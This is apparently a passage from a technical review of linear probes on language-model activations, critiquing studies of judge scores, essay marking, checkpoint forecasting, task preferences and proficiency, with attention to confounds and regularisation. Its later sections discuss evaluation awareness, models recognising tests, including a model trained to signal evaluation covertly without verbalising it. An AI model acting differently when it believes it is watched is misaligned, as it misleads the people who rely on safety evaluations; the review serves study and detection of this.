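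Refitting the five output probabilities removes most of this mismatch. On fluency, it accounts for about 80% of the SAE probe's improvement over the stated score for Gemma, and 70% for Qwen. The remaining gaps of 0.18 and 0.21 are better evidence that the activations contain information about fluency that is missing from the output. On coherence, refitting barely helps Gemma and makes Qwen worse, so learning the experts' scale can't explain why the probes do better there.

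The probe's 0.68 for coherence is high compared with agreement between people. The alpha between one expert and the median of the other two was 0.60 for coherence, 0.75 for consistency, 0.57 for fluency and 0.42 for relevance. The comparison favours the probe, because it was compared with the median of three experts' marks, which is less noisy than a median of two.

The probes may have learned to recognise which system wrote a summary. Sixteen systems wrote the summaries, and the random split put summaries from the same systems in both the training and test sets. A system's identity explains up to 31% of the variance in expert marks. Testing the probes on systems left out of training would be a stronger test. A baseline using 13 surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached an alpha of at most 0.14, but it predicted the same mark for every summary on fluency and consistency, so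 it is an easy baseline to beat.

### Predictive features with unrelated descriptions

When Haldar and colleagues changed the penalty from 0.01 to 1,000, the ranking of the feature sets stayed the same. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on careful tuning, though the probes' weights may still have changed.

The choice of features was also fairly stable. When Haldar and colleagues selected Gemma's features separately on each half of the training data, an average of 86% of the features in the shorter list also appeared in the longer one. When they shuffled the experts' marks, they selected only 2 to 5 features per criterion, compared with 42 to 87 for the real marks.

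Yet the features' published descriptions have little to do with summaries. The Gemma probes used 140 different features across the four criteria, and 113 of them had a description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The largest groups concerned numbers (36 features) and code or markup (21). A search for words related to the four criteria matched only 13% of the entries, and many of those matches were accidental, such as "code structure delimiters", which matched "structure".

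The descriptions may be incomplete, because a small language model wrote them from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A feature that responds to numbers on web pages could have another role in judging. Features for numbers are also unsurprising at the last token, where the judge is about to output a number. Still, a short list of features helps only if the features are meaningful. The SAE features also didn't improve prediction much over the full activation, which is consistent with the earlier results on SAE probes.

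### Ratings that don't need labels

A judge's output probabilities contain some of the information missing from its written mark. When Girrbach and colleagues asked Phi-4 to rate pairs of responses out of 10, it gave both the same mark in about 40% of pairs. When they sampled marks repeatedly, even the most consistent of 12 judges gave its most common mark only 70% to 80% of the time.

Girrbach and colleagues tried two ways of using the probabilities without fitting anything. In the first, they averaged the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. In the second, they asked the model whether the response was good and took the probability of "yes". They compared both with the linear probes described earlier. The table gives average pairwise accuracy over ten benchmarks.

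| Judge | Written mark | Weighted mark | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus | 66% | Failed | 7% | 73% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, one of the methods without labels was as accurate as the probe. These models' output probabilities therefore contained enough information to match the probe's accuracy, so its advantage over the written mark doesn't have to come from its labels. Phi-4's weighted and written marks correlated equally well with the reference marks (0.59), and both did better than the probe. The probe was most useful for Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, which didn't follow the prompts for the other two methods.

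The probes in the table learned from pairs of responses labelled with GPT-4's preferences. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without preference labels, treating responses from strong models as good and those from weak models as bad. These were almost as accurate, at 79% for Phi-4 and 78% for Qwen3-14B.

The choice of labels mattered more when the judges had to rank 22 responses to the same prompt. Phi-4's written marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini. The probe trained on preferences reached 0.43, while the one trained on strong and weak models reached 0.33. The preference-trained probe may have benefited from training on prompts from the same dataset as the test.

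### Marks for essays on a new topic

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, tested whether probes can mark essays on a question they were not trained on. They trained the probes on student essays from seven questions and tested them on essays from an eighth. They probed the output of each attention head, the part of a layer that copies information between tokens, rather than the residual stream, and took it at the last token of the prompt. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. The ridge penalty was 0.01 throughout. With only 128 inputs per probe and thousands of essays, the probes probably overfitted little, so a larger penalty would have had little to correct.

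The best probes reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.654 on Qwen3-8B and 0.652 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier essay-marking system. But Chi and colleagues chose the best head using the test essays, and they say the comparison doesn't show that their method is better. The bias from choosing on test data, described earlier for layers, is probably larger with 1,024 heads to choose from. Some heads' predictions also happen to fit a new question's marking scale better than others', and choosing on the test set favours those heads.

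Neural network probes did worse than linear probes, with an average kappa of 0.554 on Qwen3-8B. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes essay quality linearly. The gap was small for overall marks (0.689 against 0.709) and large for organisation (0.296 against 0.590). Raters marked organisation on only half of the questions, so the neural networks may have had too little data for such traits.

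A more informative experiment removed parts of the prompt. The full prompt contained the essay question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate a particular trait. For Llama-2-7B, kappa fell from 0.652 to 0.576 without the question, to 0.541 without the instruction, and to 0.527 without either. The essays and marks stayed the same, so the difference must come from how the model processed the text. It is less clear that the model was evaluating the essay, because removing the instruction also moves the probe to the last token of the essay, where the activations may contain less information about the whole text. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated one of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

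### Forecasting a checkpoint's benchmark results

Developers test a model repeatedly during training, and generating all the answers takes time. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, instead predicted the model's success on each question from its activations. They worked mainly with checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo3-7B. Their probes predicted what share of eight attempts at a question would be correct. The AUC measures how well a probe separates questions with at least four correct attempts from the rest.

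| Predictor | Average AUC over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on the model's loss | 0.580 |
| Linear probes, averaged over all layers | 0.581 |
| Adapters added to the model's weights | 0.676 |
| Small transformer that reads every layer | 0.789 |

Liu and colleagues' linear probes did little better than guessing, and their AUC on MATH was only 0.47. Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes reached about 0.85 on MATH, though for different, fully trained models. Part of the difference may come from Liu and colleagues' method, which fitted a linear regression at each layer and averaged all the predictions, including those from poor layers. They describe no regularisation penalty and no choice of layer or token. Testing tuned ridge probes at the best layer would show how much of the gap between 0.58 and 0.79 comes from nonlinear information.

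The small transformer reads the whole sequence of activations and can do a lot of its own processing, so it may partly learn which questions are hard. Its results on later checkpoints are consistent with this. When trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps, it had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a stable relation between activations and success, but the scores could also be similar because questions that are hard early in training tend to be hard later.

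One experiment tested whether the probe responds to changes in the model itself by adding random noise to a checkpoint's weights. With the stronger noise, the actual average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the predicted score fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The predicted fall was less than a third of the actual one, so the probe could reveal a serious problem but would badly underestimate its severity.

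Once trained, the probe takes about 3 minutes per checkpoint, compared with 47 minutes for generating the answers. For checkpoints trained to reason at length, it is about 230 times faster than generation.

### Targets, depth and the role of labels

The studies use different measures, so their scores can't be ranked against one another, but each can be compared with a baseline on its own task.

| Study and target | Activations | Penalty | Baseline | Linear probe |
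|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, human difficulty | Template tokens after the question | Ridge, tuned | Word counts, 0.72–0.74 | 0.83–0.87 (Spearman) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, model's success rate | Template tokens after the question | Ridge, tuned | Word counts, 0.25–0.47 | 0.40–0.64 (Spearman) |
| Haldar and colleagues, fluency, Gemma | Last prompt token, layer 53 | L2, fixed at 10 | Refitted probabilities, 0.38 | 0.58 (alpha) |
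| Girrbach and colleagues, preferred response, Phi-4 | Position of the rating | None described | Weighted mark, 0.80 | 0.80 (pairwise accuracy) |
| Chi and colleagues, essay marks | Last token, one attention head | Ridge, fixed at 0.01 | Earlier system, 0.60 | 0.65 (kappa, head chosen on test data) |
| Liu and colleagues, checkpoint's success | All layers, averaged | None described | Model's loss, 0.58 | 0.58 (AUC) |

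Difficulty for humans and the quality of a finished text depend on what is already in the prompt. A model's success is probably harder to predict because it also depends on an answer the model hasn't written yet.

The best depth for probing varied across studies. On MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did best at layers 15 to 17 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B and at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Gemma, the number of SAE features related to coherence rose from 0 at layer 16 to 3 at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53. For some essay traits, heads in layers 10 to 16 of Llama-2-7B did better than those in layers 21 to 25. These results may differ partly because the researchers probed different parts of the models. A head's output contains only what that head adds to the residual stream, so a late head that predicts a trait poorly doesn't show that the model has lost the information.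 Liu and colleagues' small transformer did almost as well with the first 16 of 32 layers (0.773) as with all of them (0.789), but fell to 0.701 with the first 8.

A probe's inputs are the model's activations, but its weights are fitted to the labels. Suppose a judge model's activations encode grammatical errors and missing capitals separately, and its stated score deducts marks for both. A probe fitted to the marks of experts who ignored capitals will give missing capitals no weight, so it will agree with the experts better than the stated score does.

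A probe that beats a model's stated score is therefore weak evidence that the model had already formed the better judgement. The evidence is strongest for Phi-4, whose own probabilities match the probe without any labels. For Gemma's fluency scores, most of the improvement comes from learning the experts' scale. Only the smaller gap that remains after refitting the probabilities suggests that the output has lost information.

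## Whether a probe survives a change of data

A random split can't expose a confound, because anything that goes with the target in the training rows also goes with it in the test rows. Suppose a researcher wants a probe that tells test questions from ordinary requests. The data have equal numbers of each, but every test question is multiple-choice and every request is free text. Let *y* be 1 for a test and −1 for a request, and let *f* be 1 for multiple choice and −1 for free text. One neuron responds to the prompt's purpose, and another responds more strongly to its format:

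$$h_1 = y, \qquad h_2 = 3f$$

In these data *f* always equals *y*, so ridge gives the neurons weights in the ratio 1 to 3, and the prediction is proportional to $y + 9f$. The probe classifies every held-out prompt correctly. But a request rewritten as a multiple-choice question gives −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe classifies it as a test. A test question in free text gives 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies it as a request. More examples from the same sources would not reveal the problem.

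Researchers can break the link between a confound and the target by holding out a whole topic, source or format, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries and eras. This works only if the confound differs between groups. For example, a probe that relies on the multiple-choice format still passes if the held-out benchmark is also multiple-choice. A stricter test changes the target while keeping the text almost the same.

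Subtracting the confound from the activations is less reliable. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for whether a problem called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning, using 250 problems of each type. The probe was 100% accurate in cross-validation. They then used ridge regression to remove from the activations whatever a problem's source, number of answer options and response length could predict, and accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But each type of problem came from a single benchmark, so source and reasoning type were the same variable. Removing the source gives all three types nearly the same average activation. By the theorem from *LEACE* described earlier, a linear classifier can then do little better than chance, even if the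 model does represent reasoning types. Neither the 100% accuracy nor the fall to chance is therefore evidence about whether the model represents them.

### Task preferences in Gemma-3-27B

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a ridge probe that passes many of the stronger tests. The target is how much the language model Gemma-3-27B prefers a task. The study repeatedly showed the model two tasks, let it choose one to complete, and gave each of 10,000 tasks a score μ that best explained the choices:

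$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The probe's inputs were standardised activations from layer 31 of 62, from prompts with a single task. The study tuned the penalty on 2,000 new tasks and tested the probe on another 2,000, where its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the scores.

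Topic is a confound because the model strongly prefers mathematics and avoids harmful requests. The study therefore left out each of 12 topics in turn and compared three sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Correlation on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B before instruction tuning | 0.63 |
| Text embedding of the task | 0.35 |

The text embedding comes from a small model, so it is a fairly easy baseline to beat. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning is a harder baseline. It has not learned to act as an assistant, yet its activations predict the assistant's preferences fairly well, probably because they represent the tasks in detail. The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 is better evidence that the probe reads more than a description of the task.

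The study then used system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) such as "You hate cheese" to change the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The new preference scores correlated only 0.11 with the old ones, but the original probe still predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. A probe might pass this test by responding to hostile words about cheese, so the study also used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which expressed either an interest or a dislike. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

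The probe did less well when the model played characters whose preferences were only implied. Its correlation with the character's preferences was 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, 0.73 for a lover of beauty, 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist. The sadist's favourite tasks were harmful requests. One explanation is that the probe partly measures harmfulness, which was associated with low preference in its training data. A probe trained on the villain's preferences had a correlation of 0.68 with the sadist's. The study suggests that the two characters share some evaluative structure, but the villain's probe may simply have learned that harmful tasks are preferred.

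With 2,000 training tasks in total, training on four characters instead of one raised the average correlation on other characters from 0.49 to 0.71.

The study steered the model on 300 pairs of tasks where its choice was already uncertain, adding the probe direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it on the other's. This had a modest effect, shifting the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had almost no effect. Stronger steering made the output incoherent. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to Gemma-3-27B and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, again with a text-only baseline.

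### Language proficiency across corpora

Probes for language proficiency do much worse on texts from new sources. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used 6,049 texts by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. The probes predicted the writer's level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. They fitted five kinds of probe to seven models and compared results from splitting the data at random with results from holding out one corpus at a time. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa.

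| Predictor | Random split | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The best probes scored above 0.7 on the random split. On held-out corpora, the average probe was only 0.043 better than three measures of length. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the corpora, such as topic and language, rather than a general measure of proficiency.

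Part of the fall in kappa comes from the test. The corpora differ in average level, so recognising the corpus helps a probe on a mixed test set. A predictor that gave every text its corpus's unrounded average level would have a kappa of about 0.28, based on the number of texts at each level. That advantage disappears when all the test texts come from one corpus. Rating standards may also differ between corpora, which would lower kappa even if the probe ranked the texts correctly. Rank correlations within each corpus would show how much of the ranking survives.

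The choice of penalty may have made the ridge probes worse. It was fixed at 1 for every model, although the activation vectors ranged from 768 to 4,096 numbers. In the three Qwen3 models, the ridge probes' average kappa on held-out corpora fell from 0.401 to 0.323 to 0.248 as the vectors got wider, while the neural network classifiers' average rose slightly, from 0.377 to 0.406. In the random split, the ridge probe for the widest model had 4,096 weights and about 4,800 training texts, close to the ratio at which a weakly penalised fit is least stable. A stronger penalty might recover some of the loss, but probably not all of it, since every kind of probe did worse on new corpora.

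### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe that predicts if a model will answer correctly transfers between subjects. They took activations from six language models after each question and before the answer, and used a difference-of-means probe. The baseline was a logistic regression on a text embedding of the question. They trained both predictors only on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

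| Test questions | Probe | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text embedding did better than the probe for five of the six models, so a random split would have made it look like the better method. On cities, birth years and simple sums, the probe did better for every model. The probe seems to pick up information about the model's knowledge that isn't in the wording of the questions.

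The probe was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions. But the probe did well on simple sums, so arithmetic itself is unlikely to be the cause, and the need for several steps of reasoning may matter more. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations for these problems contain a usable signal, but along a different direction. Training on more trivia questions would not have helped, because the probe performed as well with 2,560 questions as with the full set of 48,540.

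### Evaluation awareness and prompt format

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. It matters because safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved better during them. Researchers have tried to detect it with probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed mean-difference directions from six training datasets at each of 80 layers. For each dataset, it kept the direction that scored best on one set of labelled prompts. It compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that length is a weak baseline on that scoring set, with an AUC of 0.595, while a classifier that uses only how often each word appears reaches 0.993.

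*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate purpose from format. The first two were standard benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, matched in length. For the third, a language model rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. The fourth was opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. Devbunova fitted L2-penalised logistic probes to standardised activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only the first two groups for the standard probe and all four for the paired probe. The table shows the share of each group that the probes at layer 24 classified as tests.

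| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | Free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue openings | Test | Free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe makes the errors the two-neuron example predicts, so it mostly responds to format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, which suggests the probe responds to the benchmark template rather than formal language.

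The paired probe's results are less convincing because Devbunova tested it on a random fifth of the same four groups, and all the prompts in a group have the same label. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising where a prompt came from, for example by distinguishing MuTual dialogues from user requests. A better test would use prompts from new sources for each group.

The labels are also debatable. The opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a test, so a model might reasonably treat it as ordinary conversation. A request rewritten with four answer options does look like a test, and a model could use the same cue to recognise real tests. The experiment shows that the standard probe does not track a prompt's origin, but it leaves open whether the model itself uses format to judge whether it is being tested.

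### Evidence after controlling for format

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models directly whether prompts came from tests. The models' best AUC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.622 on Devbunova's four groups. Probes seemed much more robust, keeping an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded held-out prompts even as one model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, the prompts came from the scoring set that word counts can separate almost perfectly, and the rewording may have left many of those clues in place. Testing the same probes on Devbunova's four groups would be a stronger check.

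If the prompts used to compute a direction all share a format, the direction can't reflect differences in format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computed directions from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, these directions separated user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. This is better evidence that the probes detect something besides format, but the requests and benchmark questions still differ in format and wording, and the AUC was below chance at some layers. The probes' scores also had almost no correlation with what the models wrote about being tested, though at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation to predict.

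All these tests label a prompt by its source, which doesn't show whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used probes fitted on the original model to predict which prompts would produce the symbol. The table gives AUCs for the best of ten probes and for a direction derived from contrasting prompts like those of Heidari and colleagues, both applied to activations from just before the model began to reason.

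| Prompts | Probe trained on reasoning about tests | Direction from contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user requests) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning benchmark) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BBH mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The best probe was clearly useful only on WildChat.

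The symbol is an imperfect label because it mostly follows cues typical of test questions. It appeared on 99.7% of prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5% from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It depends on more than format, since telling the model that it was not under evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset. The extra training may also have changed the model's representations, which would put probes from the original model at a disadvantage.

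Steering activations towards "evaluation" along the contrast direction at six layers raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0.2%. The direction therefore affects whether the model produces the symbol, even though natural variation along it hardly predicts when the symbol will appear. Nayan and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by steering, while random directions had no such effect. These results suggest that models represent something related to being tested, but no probe has yet detected it reliably from one prompt to the next.

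### A direction for every wording

The researcher's choice of wording for the contrasting prompts is a further problem. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to announce ordinary use, placed each of the 36 combinations around identical tasks, and computed a mean-difference direction for each. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

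The wording also determined how the probe's score appeared to change with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores.

Noël calculated how reliably the scores would compare the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With one wording, reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. These figures are rough because they come from four models, but in two other model families the trend with size was also positive or negative depending on the wording.

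### What a penalty can and cannot remove

Noël's cosine of 0.9995 implies that there is almost no sampling noise for a penalty to remove. Ridge and Lasso shrink weights that come from chance covariances, but a confound's covariance with the target is real in the training data, so the probe tends to keep using the confound.

In the opening example, ridge gives the same direction at every penalty. Lasso is worse because it uses only the format neuron, which can make the same prediction with a third of the weight. Standardising the neurons makes their ridge weights equal, but the probe then outputs zero for every mismatched prompt.

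A strong penalty can even increase a probe's reliance on a confound. Suppose format and purpose disagree in 5% of the training prompts, split equally between the two kinds of mismatch, so that their correlation is 0.9. The ridge prediction is then proportional to

$$(1.71 + \lambda/n)\,y + 8.1\,(\lambda/n)\,f$$

OLS uses only the purpose neuron, because the mismatched prompts show which neuron predicts the label. With λ/n = 0.1, purpose still affects the score more than format does, in the ratio 1.81 to 0.81. With λ/n = 1, format affects it more, in the ratio 8.1 to 2.71, and the probe gets every mismatched prompt wrong, though its accuracy on a random split would still be 95%. Ridge shifts towards the format neuron because that neuron's activation varies more.

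The best penalty for new data can therefore differ from the best one for held-out rows of the old data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that the best penalty can even be negative, which enlarges the weights. In one of its examples, every input has twice the effect on the target in the new data, so shrinking the weights moves them further from the right values. A researcher who expects new topics or corpora should choose λ by leaving out whole topics or corpora, and keep a further group for the final test. This can favour a penalty that makes the probe rely less on the confound, but only if the training data include cases where the confound does not match the target.
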